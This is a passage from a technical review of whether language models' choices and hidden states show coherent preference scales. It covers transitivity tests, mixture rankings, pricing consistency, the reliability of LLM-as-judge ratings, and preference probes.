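Each choice follows a consistent ranking, but the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. When choices come from a mixture of rankings, these three probabilities can add up to at most 2, a limit that Regenwetter and colleagues tested. If the three are equal, each can therefore be at most two-thirds.

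To look for such mixtures, the researchers fitted a model with up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

For each comparison, the language model uses ranking k with probability π. It then flips a coin with probability α, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model with that ranking's scores θ. The coin flips allow for cases in which a model picks at random instead of judging.

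The researchers summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, which takes the weights into account:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\Big).$$

Two rankings with equal weight give 2, and a ranking with almost all the weight gives a number close to 1. The human answers to the Moral Machine split into rankings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which gives 2.6. The largest favours children and pregnant women. The second favours high-status people, such as doctors and executives, over them. The mixture model can therefore recover sensible groups from people we would expect to disagree.

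The effective numbers for the language models ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. An asterisk marks the four fits in which the estimation procedure did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
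| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

One ranking is enough in eight of the 28 cases, and almost enough in a ninth. In all eight, the earlier test still rejected a single scale with equal noise. OLMo's choices about half-lives had one of the largest excess deficits, 0.077, but the mixture model found only one ranking in them, so something other than a mixture of rankings must cause at least some of the violations. The highest estimated numbers of rankings may be unreliable because they are close to the maximum of five that the researchers allowed, and in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

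A mixture has more parameters than a single ranking, so it should fit better whether or not the extra rankings are real. The researchers therefore tested it on pairs left out of the fit. In most cases, the mixture predicted choice probabilities for these pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives. They were small or absent for jokes and city populations, which weakens the evidence that OLMo's 4.86 rankings of cities are real.

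### Several rankings of the same facts

A model could plausibly contain several moral rankings, but there is only one correct ranking of cities by population. Chawla and colleagues attribute the extra rankings on the factual tasks to confusion about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B places it third in two of its rankings, which have weights of 29 and 12 per cent, and 41st in the ranking with the largest weight. About 14 per cent of triples that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 6 per cent of all triples. Qwen 2.5 14B has a similar problem with Louisville.

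A single ranking could also describe this confusion if Denver had a much larger variance than other cities. Denver's value would then sometimes be very high and sometimes very low, like that of joke A in the earlier example. Chawla and colleagues did not compare their mixture with such a model, since both of their single-ranking models apply the same amount of noise to every item. Their held-out results are therefore good evidence against the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but they don't show that several rankings predict better than one ranking with unequal noise. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot use their data to distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items.

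Having a model repeatedly rank all 50 items in a single response could separate these explanations. Many items should change places together if the model switches between rankings, whereas Denver should move up and down without the others if the noise is independent for each item.

### Accurate predictions from a rejected scale

A single ranking can predict a model's choices with high accuracy even when the data reject a single scale, because Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy measure counts only which option in each pair the model chooses more often. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C 70 per cent of the time and B, C, A 30 per cent of the time. It then chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C every time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. The ranking A, B, C predicts the majority choice in all three pairs, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. But strong stochastic transitivity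 would require the model to choose A over C every time, and the actual rate is 30 percentage points lower.

Inconsistency about a few items also has little effect on overall accuracy. Denver appears in 49 of the 1,225 pairs of cities, or 4 per cent. If a model's choices among the other 49 cities were perfectly consistent, one ranking would predict at least 96 per cent of its majority choices, even if that ranking got every pair with Denver wrong.

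The two studies also used different kinds of options. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes range from receiving ten dollars to an asteroid destroying much of the world, and most random pairs of them are easy to order. The 50 jokes are much more alike. A statistical test can also detect very small departures from a scale when a model makes many choices per pair. GPT-OSS 20B's excess deficit on jokes was statistically significant but only about one percentage point.

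*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether the preferences of nine model variants changed steadily across options arranged in ordered tiers. Smoothly ordered curves fitted the choices well, with an average R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the same choices averaged only 59.5 per cent on strict consistency with the order, whereas a coherent evaluator would score close to 100.

Mazeika and colleagues' 92 per cent accuracy therefore supports an approximate ordinal scale over very different outcomes. It is weaker evidence for their conclusion that AI systems have coherent values that shape their outputs, because several rankings that mostly agree could produce the same accuracy. Their probes test whether a scale can be read from the models' activations, which is a separate question.

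### Do models rank moral principles?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested both accounts on five newer models. The models had to choose the worse of two moral violations, each described in one sentence, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows. The violations covered seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers sorted the violations into six levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model.

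They turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model's output, so random sampling could not affect the results. They then tested whether each set of probabilities fitted any of three descriptions. The first, the weak utility model, requires a ranking of the principles in which the higher-ranked principle in every pair gets a probability of at least one half, which is the same as weak stochastic transitivity. The second raises that threshold to 0.9. The third allows any mixture of rankings.

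| Model | One ranking, at least 0.5 | One ranking, at least 0.9 | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the structure in these choices is partial and unstable. But the failures of the weak utility model are milder than they look in the table. Each set contains 35 triples and fails if even one is cyclic. Fifteen of the 24 failing sets had exactly one cyclic triple, and across all 60 sets only 39 of 2,100 triples (1.9 per cent) were cyclic. Coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles only 0.24 per cent of the time, so 36 consistent sets out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. The test also makes no allowance for near-ties, so a preference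 of 51 per cent can complete a cycle.

More seriously, reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the list of cyclic triples in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, Grok rated violations of physical care as the worst in one order and the second least bad in the other, and most of the other principles moved in the same way. A model that chose mainly by position would reverse its ranking like this. Each set contains only one order, so position bias may have produced some of the cycles and some of the consistent rankings.

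Only 13 sets passed the mixture test, although it allows many rankings. The test covers the Bradley–Terry model, Thurstonian models with any variances, and the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted. In the 47 sets that failed, neither one noisy scale nor several rankings can reproduce the probabilities exactly. Position bias could be responsible too. For example, if A, B and C score 1, 0.5 and 0, and the first slot adds 1.5, a model chooses the first option with probability 0.88 when A comes before B, 0.88 when B comes before C, and 0.62 when C comes before A. These add up to 2.38, but a mixture of rankings allows at most 2.

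More sets fit one ranking than fit a mixture, but this does not make one ranking the better explanation, because the weak utility model allows up to half of the choices for each pair to go against the ranking, while the mixture test has no separate allowance for error.

Once Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak utility test and the mixture test, and all four ranked physical care first. Gemini passed the mixture test on average although it had failed it in every individual set, which Wasson and colleagues call an aggregation artifact. Averaging can produce data that fit a mixture of rankings even when the individual sets don't. If every set already fits, the average must fit too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture.

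Averaging can also create a cycle from sets of probabilities that each fit a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example with two sets of probabilities for choosing A over B, B over C and A over C. The first set, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, fits the ranking A, B, C. The second, 0.2, 0.9 and 0, fits B, C, A. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Averaging over the two orders is also the usual remedy for position bias, so some of the shared ranking may be real. The researchers averaged over order and severity together, so it is impossible to tell how much. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to choices pooled over four wordings and both orders, which raises a similar question. If a model had one ranking for each wording, the pooled data would look like a mixture of up to four. Fitting the mixture separately for each wording would show whether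 a model still has several rankings when the wording stays the same.

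## Do judges agree with themselves about how much better one option is?

A judge whose preferences form no cycles can still contradict itself about the distances between options. Write d(A,B) for the judge's answer to the question of how much better A is than B. A scale u with d(A,B) = u(A) − u(B) for every pair exists exactly when the answers around every closed loop sum to zero, for example

$$d(A,B) + d(B,C) + d(C,A) = 0.$$

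Ford and colleagues prove that a scale exists exactly when the differences around every loop sum to zero. If a scale exists, each option's number is added once and subtracted once around the loop, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, all paths between two options give the same total, so we can assign 0 to one option and give every other option the total along any path to it. Ten options have 45 pairwise differences. If a scale exists, any nine that link all ten options determine the other 36, whereas a consistent order constrains only the signs of the differences.

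The judge's answers must also agree across different ways of asking. If it assigns values to A and B separately, the difference between those values should match the answer it gives when asked for the difference directly.

### Two ways to price a flight

Suppose a language model advises a traveller on two flights.

| | Flight X, 8 hours | Flight Y, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | $200 | $260 |
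| Most the traveller would pay, according to the model | $250 | $340 |
| Value minus price | $50 | $80 |

These answers imply that Y is the better offer by 30 dollars. If a researcher then asks how much Y's price would have to change to make the traveller indifferent, the model should answer +30. An answer of +10 would still mean Y is better, but it differs from the first estimate by 20 dollars, or 9 per cent of the average listed price. An answer of −10 would mean X is better, so the two ways of asking would lead to different bookings. The calculation assumes what economists call quasi-linearity, which means that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, so a dollar counts the same at every price.

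Ford and colleagues put both kinds of question to six models in July 2026. The models read a short description of a user, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare, and answered questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each domain had three descriptions, and there were 48 comparisons in all. For each comparison, the researchers asked about the difference directly and along two paths, each through an intermediate offer. In total, there were 240 questions about pairs of offers and 60 about single items. Each model answered every question 15 times in separate conversations, and the researchers compared the averages.

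For each combination of domain and description, they gave every item the dollar value that best fitted all the answers and measured the error that remained. They then simulated how much error random variation alone would leave. All six models failed the joint test of whether each of the nine combinations has one set of values that fits its answers. Five models failed in all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four.

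| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Path and direct answer disagree | Separate and direct answers disagree | Preferred offer reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 69% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 39% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 40% | 65% | 4.2% |
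| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55% | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6% | 42% | 2.1% |

Errors are given as a share of the average listed price. The last column counts reversals between the separate and direct answers. Two estimates count as disagreeing if the 95 per cent confidence interval for their difference excludes zero. A consistent model's estimates would disagree about 5 per cent of the time by chance, which is close to Qwen's 6 per cent on paths. But Qwen's errors on flights and hotels were the largest of the six, so noisier answers may have made its inconsistencies harder to detect.

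The separate and direct answers disagreed in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, but the favoured offer differed in only 2 to 12.5 per cent. Hotels had the largest errors but only 1 of the 19 such reversals across all models, while flights had 12 and apartments had 6. The hotel rooms ranged from half a star to five stars and from 100 to 1,000 dollars a night, so one offer was probably often so much better that even a large error could not change which one was favoured.

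The models may have had stable values for the rooms despite the large hotel errors. The fitting procedure explains part of the error. For each description, it fitted 23 answers about hotels with three room values, but 38 answers about flights with 19 flight values, and more adjustable values can absorb more error. If the inconsistencies were independent and equally large, this difference would make the remaining error for hotels only about a third larger than for flights, but it was four to nine times as large. The assumption about prices may matter more, because every room appeared at all three prices while most flights appeared at only one. If a model treats 100 dollars as less important when a room costs 1,000 dollars, its answers about hotels will violate quasi-linearity, even though a reasonable person might answer the same way.

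Ford and colleagues also divided four comparisons into smaller and smaller steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the sum of the steps and the direct answer rose from 8 per cent of the price with two steps to 36 per cent with sixteen. For GPT-5.5, it rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Some growth is unavoidable, because a sum of sixteen answers accumulates more error than a sum of two. Independent errors of constant size would make the gap 2.4 times as large, which would explain GPT-5.5's increase but not GPT-OSS's. Rounding every small difference in the same direction would make the gap grow faster, but four comparisons are too few to establish a pattern.

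These figures probably leave out inconsistency caused by wording, because the researchers used a single wording for each kind of question. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices to estimate how much they would pay, and found that the estimates varied widely when the questions were paraphrased.

Ford and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for. Researchers have long studied people who choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one, as *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes. The audit also did not cover judgments of answers, which have no listed price to serve as a common unit.

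### Ratings against comparisons

An LLM judge can rate two answers separately or compare them directly. A rating point and a choice probability have different units, so researchers usually check only whether the answer with the higher rating wins the comparison. Using ratings from 1 to 5, Wang, Song and colleagues found that the two methods conflicted on 23 per cent of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28 per cent for GPT-4o, 30 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 37 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B.

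These rates overstate how often a lower-rated answer wins. A pair also counts as a conflict if the ratings are equal but the comparison has a winner, or if the ratings differ but the comparison is a tie. If a judge used all five ratings equally often, a fifth of random pairs would have equal ratings, and every one with a winner would count as a conflict. An ordinal scale rounded to five levels could therefore produce a rate close to that of Llama-3.1-70B. For GPT-4o, switching to averaged ratings out of 100 lowered the rate only from 28 to 23 per cent, so coarse ratings can't explain all the conflicts. Some of the rest could come from comparisons that end in a tie because the verdict depends on the order of the answers.

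Ties are common partly because judges give most answers high ratings. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. Some judges gave even the rejected answers an average rating between 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. When judges rated the same answer repeatedly with random sampling, the most stable gave their most common rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and the least stable 40 to 50 per cent.

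A finer scale reduces ties, but it doesn't always reveal a preference that the coarse scale had hidden. The results for two of the judges show the difference:

| Judge and scale | Preferred answer rated higher | Tie | Rejected answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
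| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

For Llama, correct orderings rose by 11 percentage points and wrong ones by 4, so the finer scale recovered some information. For InternLM, both rose by about 17 points, as they would have with random tie-breaking.

A judge may also use only a few of the numbers on its scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated answers from 0 to 100 but gave two answers to the same prompt the same rating 67 per cent of the time. When asked to compare answers directly, it almost always picked a winner, and its choices were more accurate than those based on its ratings. GPT-5 could therefore detect differences in quality that did not appear in its ratings.

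Yagubyan (2026) is less favourable to comparisons, arguing in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that forcing a judge to choose can produce a winner even when its preference is weak or absent. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair, and rated every answer 50 times. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average rating gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet for at least half of the pairs, no more than 4 or 6 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the judge, went against the majority.

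A single scale could still produce both a small rating gap and a one-sided choice if one rating point corresponded to a large difference in log-odds. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for larger gaps. Yagubyan also found that verdicts were often unstable when the rating gap was close to zero, as a single scale would predict. Better evidence against a common scale would be pairs with equal rating gaps but very different choice probabilities, after correcting for position bias and the limit at 10.

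### The same answers on thirteen scales

If a judge has an interval scale, changing the range of permitted ratings should not matter once we convert all ratings to a common range. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. They had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on thirteen ranges, including 0 to 5, 0 to 1000 and 0.74 to 1.48, and converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 100.

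Of the other ratings, 14.2 per cent differed from the ratings on the 0 to 5 scale by more than 10 converted points, and 5.7 per cent differed by more than 20. If the judge used only whole numbers from 0 to 5, adjacent ratings would be 20 converted points apart, so rounding could explain differences of up to 10 points but not larger ones. Random variation between runs may explain some of these larger differences. Differences above 10 points occurred in 20 per cent of ratings on tasks that required judgment, such as assessing writing, and in 12 per cent on tasks with checkable answers.

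The judge's habits with numbers probably caused some of these differences. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5 per cent of ratings differed from the reference by more than 10 converted points. A judge that gives a perfect answer 7 instead of 7.2 loses 20 converted points, even if its opinion of the answer has not changed. None of these tests can show whether ratings and comparisons draw on the same internal value.

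### Estimating the answer and the judge together

Developers often average a judge's ratings, which treats them as an interval scale. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can cause distortions that more data will not fix. Suppose a judge reserves 5 for exceptional answers, so that ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 correspond to qualities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6. Chatbot X receives two ratings of 4, and chatbot Y receives a 5 and a 2. X has the higher average rating, 4 against 3.5, but Y has the higher average quality, 3.5 against 3.

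Item response theory offers a way to estimate the unequal steps. Psychologists developed it for tests, where it estimates the students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version called the graded response model. The probability that answer j receives a rating of at least k under version p of the judge's prompt is

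$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here θ is the answer's latent quality, β is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving at least that rating, and α measures how sharply the ratings respond to quality. Suppose θ is 0.5 and α is 2. A lenient judge whose β for a rating of 4 is −0.5 gives the answer at least a 4 with probability 0.88. A strict judge whose β is 1.5 does so with probability 0.12. Their ratings usually differ, but both can be consistent with the same quality under the model.

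Other researchers apply the idea to groups of judges. *AGORA* (2026) gives each judge its own α and thresholds. On a five-point scale, this takes five numbers per judge, while a full table of a judge's error rates would need 25. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the stricter Rasch model, in which a rater's severity shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every item. The difference between two items is then the same whoever rates them, so the model has the interval property by assumption.

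Choi and colleagues made three altered copies of each judge's prompt, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, and used the ratings from all four versions to estimate a single quality for each answer. They calculated the judge's reliability, which is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that comes from differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They also measured how much the spread of quality within each rating level changed between versions of the prompt. GPT-4o did well on both measures when it rated the relevance of summaries, with a reliability of 0.92. None of the seven judges met the researchers' thresholds on every criterion.

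The number of rating levels greatly affected reliability. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, its reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. Using seven points did not consistently improve reliability further.

High reliability doesn't show that a judge measures quality. When the judges rated images, their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their ratings barely correlated with human ratings. The graded response model also assumes that each answer has one latent quality, so fitting it can't by itself show that the judge has a scale.

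### Utilities in the output layer

When a judge must answer with a single letter, its choices always fit a scale within one menu. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain why. The model computes a score u, called a logit, for every possible next token, and outputs token i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}},$$

where the temperature τ controls the randomness. Economists call this formula the logit model, and for two options it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The logits can therefore serve as utilities whatever the network computes. The formula becomes testable only across menus, where the utility difference between two options should stay the same when their positions or the other options change.

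Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose, without reasoning, between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They scored the choices on six indices, each with a maximum of 1, and corrected all but completeness and reflexivity for position bias.

| Index | What it measures | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How often the model outputs one of the offered labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
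| Reflexivity | Whether two labels for the same portfolio are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Whether the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Whether preferences for A over B and B over C go with one for A over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Whether the model passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 |
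| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same after a clearly worse third joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did well on the indices that measure the order of preferences and badly on independence, which measures their size. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. Some of the high scores are easy to achieve. Any model that prefers high returns and dislikes risk passes the monotonicity test, and choosing by coin flip would score 0.5 on transitivity, because the index counts only triples whose first two choices form a chain.

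The independence scores are harder to compare between models than they look. The index is

$$I = \frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}},$$

where D is the change in the log-odds between the first two portfolios when the third joins them. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 to a change of only 17 per cent. But Llama's preferences are much weaker to begin with. One extra percentage point of expected return raises a portfolio's log-odds by 1.48 for Gemma and by 0.04 for Llama. In terms of return, the third portfolio shifts Gemma's preference by roughly 1.8 percentage points and Llama's by about 4. By that measure, the model with the lowest score is the more consistent of the two. These conversions are approximate because they start from average scores.

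Some evidence also supports an interval scale. Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility function equal to expected return minus a penalty for risk. For the seven open-weight models, it explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the log-odds of choosing one portfolio over another, after correction for position bias. Each portfolio consists of only two numbers, though, so comparing portfolios is much easier than judging an essay.

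Training can make the intensity of preferences more stable. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to produce the log-odds implied by a chosen utility function, then tested it on new menus. The shift caused by a third portfolio fell from about 4 percentage points of return to 0.1 with one target function and to 0.6 with another. Reflexivity rose from 0.84 to 0.99 with both.

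## Can a preference score be read from a model's hidden states?

A preference score can be read from the hidden states of several language models, with accuracy ranging from modest to very high. Hidden states are the activations a model produces as it reads a text. A readable score is weaker evidence of an internal scale than it seems, because the usual probe gives every answer a number regardless of what the model has stored.

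### How a preference probe works

To train a linear probe for preference, a researcher needs pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one. A language model reads the question followed by answer A, and the researcher records its activations h at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over many tokens. The model then does the same with answer B. The model's own weights do not change. The researcher fits a list of weights w so that

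$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w^{\top}(h_A - h_B)\big)$$

matches the labels as closely as possible, and tests the result on new pairs.

The formula looks like a comparison, but we can rewrite it:

$$w^{\top}(h_A - h_B) = w^{\top}h_A - w^{\top}h_B.$$

The probe computes a score for each answer and subtracts one score from the other. It is a Bradley–Terry model with the same form as the last layer of a reward model. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) points out that the probe's success therefore cannot show whether preference is a property of each answer or exists only in the comparison.

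Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and its activations for the three answers are evenly spaced around a circle. A rule that checks whether the second answer is a third of a turn anticlockwise from the first would get all three comparisons right. A linear probe would get at most two right, because scores cannot form a cycle. But if such cycles were rare, the probe would still be accurate overall, and a researcher could easily conclude that the model stores a value for each answer.

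Some researchers instead train a probe to label each answer separately as chosen or rejected, using σ(wᵀh + b). They rank a pair by comparing the two scores, which cancels b. This probe uses the same ranking rule as the difference probe and differs only in how researchers fit the weights.

### Predicting a model's own utilities

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on language models' own choices. Each model read one outcome at a time, and a probe predicted the mean and variance of that outcome's utility from the model's activations. They then checked how well these predictions explained the model's choices between outcomes.

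The probe is a harder test than fitting utilities directly, because a direct fit can give each of the 500 outcomes whatever mean and variance suit the data, while the probe has to calculate all of them from the activations with the same weights. The probes became more accurate in deeper layers and in larger models, where their accuracy approached that of the directly fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden states contain representations of utility.

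Each model read only one outcome, so its activations could not contain the result of a comparison. But a probe that only detected topics, such as money or disasters, would still predict many of the choices. Such a probe could also be more accurate on larger models, because they probably represent topics more clearly, and their choices fit a scale better.

When a probe is trained on fitted utilities, its success may show only that it has reproduced the fitted scale. A Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian fit gives every option a number even when no scale describes the choices. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of choosing A over B, B over C, C over A, and any of the three over D. By symmetry, a Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same utility and D a lower one. A probe could predict these four utilities perfectly, even though the utilities don't reflect the model's strong preferences among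 A, B and C.

Testing the probe on choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did, reduces this problem because a badly fitting scale leads to wrong predictions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained a probe on utilities from one set of measurements and tested it on utilities from an independent run with different tasks. This keeps information about the test tasks out of the training data, but the circularity remains because both runs assume a scale. Checking whether the choices fit a scale requires a separate behavioural test, such as one for strong stochastic transitivity.

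### Reading more from a judge than its verdict

Researchers who probe LLM judges usually train their probes on quality labels from people or a stronger model, not on the judge's own verdicts. These probes measure how well the judge's activations predict those labels, which may differ from what the judge prefers.

Girrbach and colleagues compared ordinary written ratings with three "latent" ratings, which they took from inside the judge as it evaluated one answer at a time:

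- the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each
- the probability that the judge says "yes" when asked whether the answer is good
- the output of a linear probe on the activations at the point where the judge would give its rating

They measured how often each method scored the preferred answer higher, and broke ties between written ratings at random. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks.

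| Judge | Written rating, 1 to 10 | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, did not follow the prompts for the two middle methods, so its output probabilities were useless. The probe still recovered information about quality from Prometheus's activations.

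The averages combine very different results from individual benchmarks. Replacing written ratings with one version of Phi-4's probe raised accuracy from 59 to 88 per cent on JudgeBench, but lowered it from 76 to 68 per cent on UltraFeedback, a large set of answers rated by GPT-4. That version was less accurate than the written ratings on four of the ten benchmarks.

The probes were also better at ordering answers than at reproducing ratings. Phi-4's written ratings correlated at 0.59 on average with ratings from people or GPT-4, compared with 0.46 to 0.47 for its probes. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on two labels, good and bad, pushes a probe's outputs towards 0 and 1. This would distort the distances between answers without changing their order, so the probe could work well as an ordinal scale but poorly as an interval scale.

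The researchers trained one version of the probe without quality labels, counting answers from stronger language models as good and answers from weaker ones as bad. For Phi-4, this version averaged 79 per cent on pairs, compared with 80 per cent for the version trained on labelled preferences. The version without labels may partly have learned to recognise the style of stronger models, which would often point to the better answer without measuring quality.

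Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, used a different kind of difference. They put both answers in one prompt and ended it with a statement that the better one was "Choice 1". They then repeated the prompt with "Choice 2" and recorded the activations φ at the final token each time. After subtracting the average activations for each ending, they fitted

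$$P(\text{Choice 1 is better}) = \sigma\big(w^{\top}(\tilde\varphi_1 - \tilde\varphi_2)\big).$$

Here the probe subtracts the activations for two verdicts, not for two answers. Both sets of activations come from a prompt that contains both answers, so they can reflect a comparison the model has already made. The preferences the probe predicts could even form cycles, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model gives each answer a value.

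As a baseline, the researchers prompted the models to compare the answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities. On MT-Bench, the probes did better than this baseline, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.8. Maiya and colleagues also built probes without labels by taking the direction along which the differences φ̃₁ − φ̃₂ varied most. On tests of text quality and common sense, these probes did better than prompting for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

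The unlabelled probes transferred well between tasks. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probe built from comparisons of news summaries scored 0.99 at choosing the sensible ending of a short story. On any given test set, changing the training set changed the score by at most 0.01. A direction that works equally well for both tasks may reflect whether the model represents a stated verdict as correct, rather than how good each text is. Maiya and colleagues describe it as a general feature of belief or judgement.

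Probes that are more accurate than the judge's own verdicts must be using information that those verdicts do not fully reflect. Maiya and colleagues tested whether the judges depended on the probes' directions by removing each one from the last token's activations at every layer. The judges' F1 scores changed by at most 0.03. The researchers take this as evidence that the judges do not use these directions, but they note that other directions may carry the same information. They also trained the probes on activations at the verdict token, while a judge computes its verdict one token earlier.

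### How 95 per cent became 65

Kirin's study illustrates how easily a preference probe can look better than it is. It uses Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a "looped" language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token, and HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose between two final replies. Kirin ran each reply through Ouro separately, with the conversation before it, and trained small probes on the model's activations to identify the reply that people had preferred.

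The third version of the paper, from November 2026, corrects three accuracy figures from the first version and withdraws the evidence for Kirin's conclusion that the model stores preference mainly as a comparison. The first version reported that a nonlinear reader, called the evaluator, was right 95.2 per cent of the time, a linear probe on differences 84.5 per cent, and a probe that judged single replies only 21.75 per cent, far below chance.

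| Reader | Version 1 | Version 3 | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 95.2% | 64.7% | position bias |
| Linear probe on differences | 84.5% | 61.5% | mirror images of training examples in the test |
| Linear probe on single replies | 21.75% | 54.9% | the other reply of the same pair in training |

The evaluator had learned to favour the first reply, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran that test on all 8,552 test pairs, accuracy was 94.9 per cent with the preferred reply first and 19.2 per cent with it second. In 75.8 per cent of pairs, the evaluator chose the first reply in both orders. Taking half the difference between the scores in the two orders removes the effect of order, as it does for an LLM judge, and gives the corrected accuracy of 64.7 per cent.

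The first version's check for order effects could not detect the problem. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, but adding the same bonus to every score does not change a correlation.

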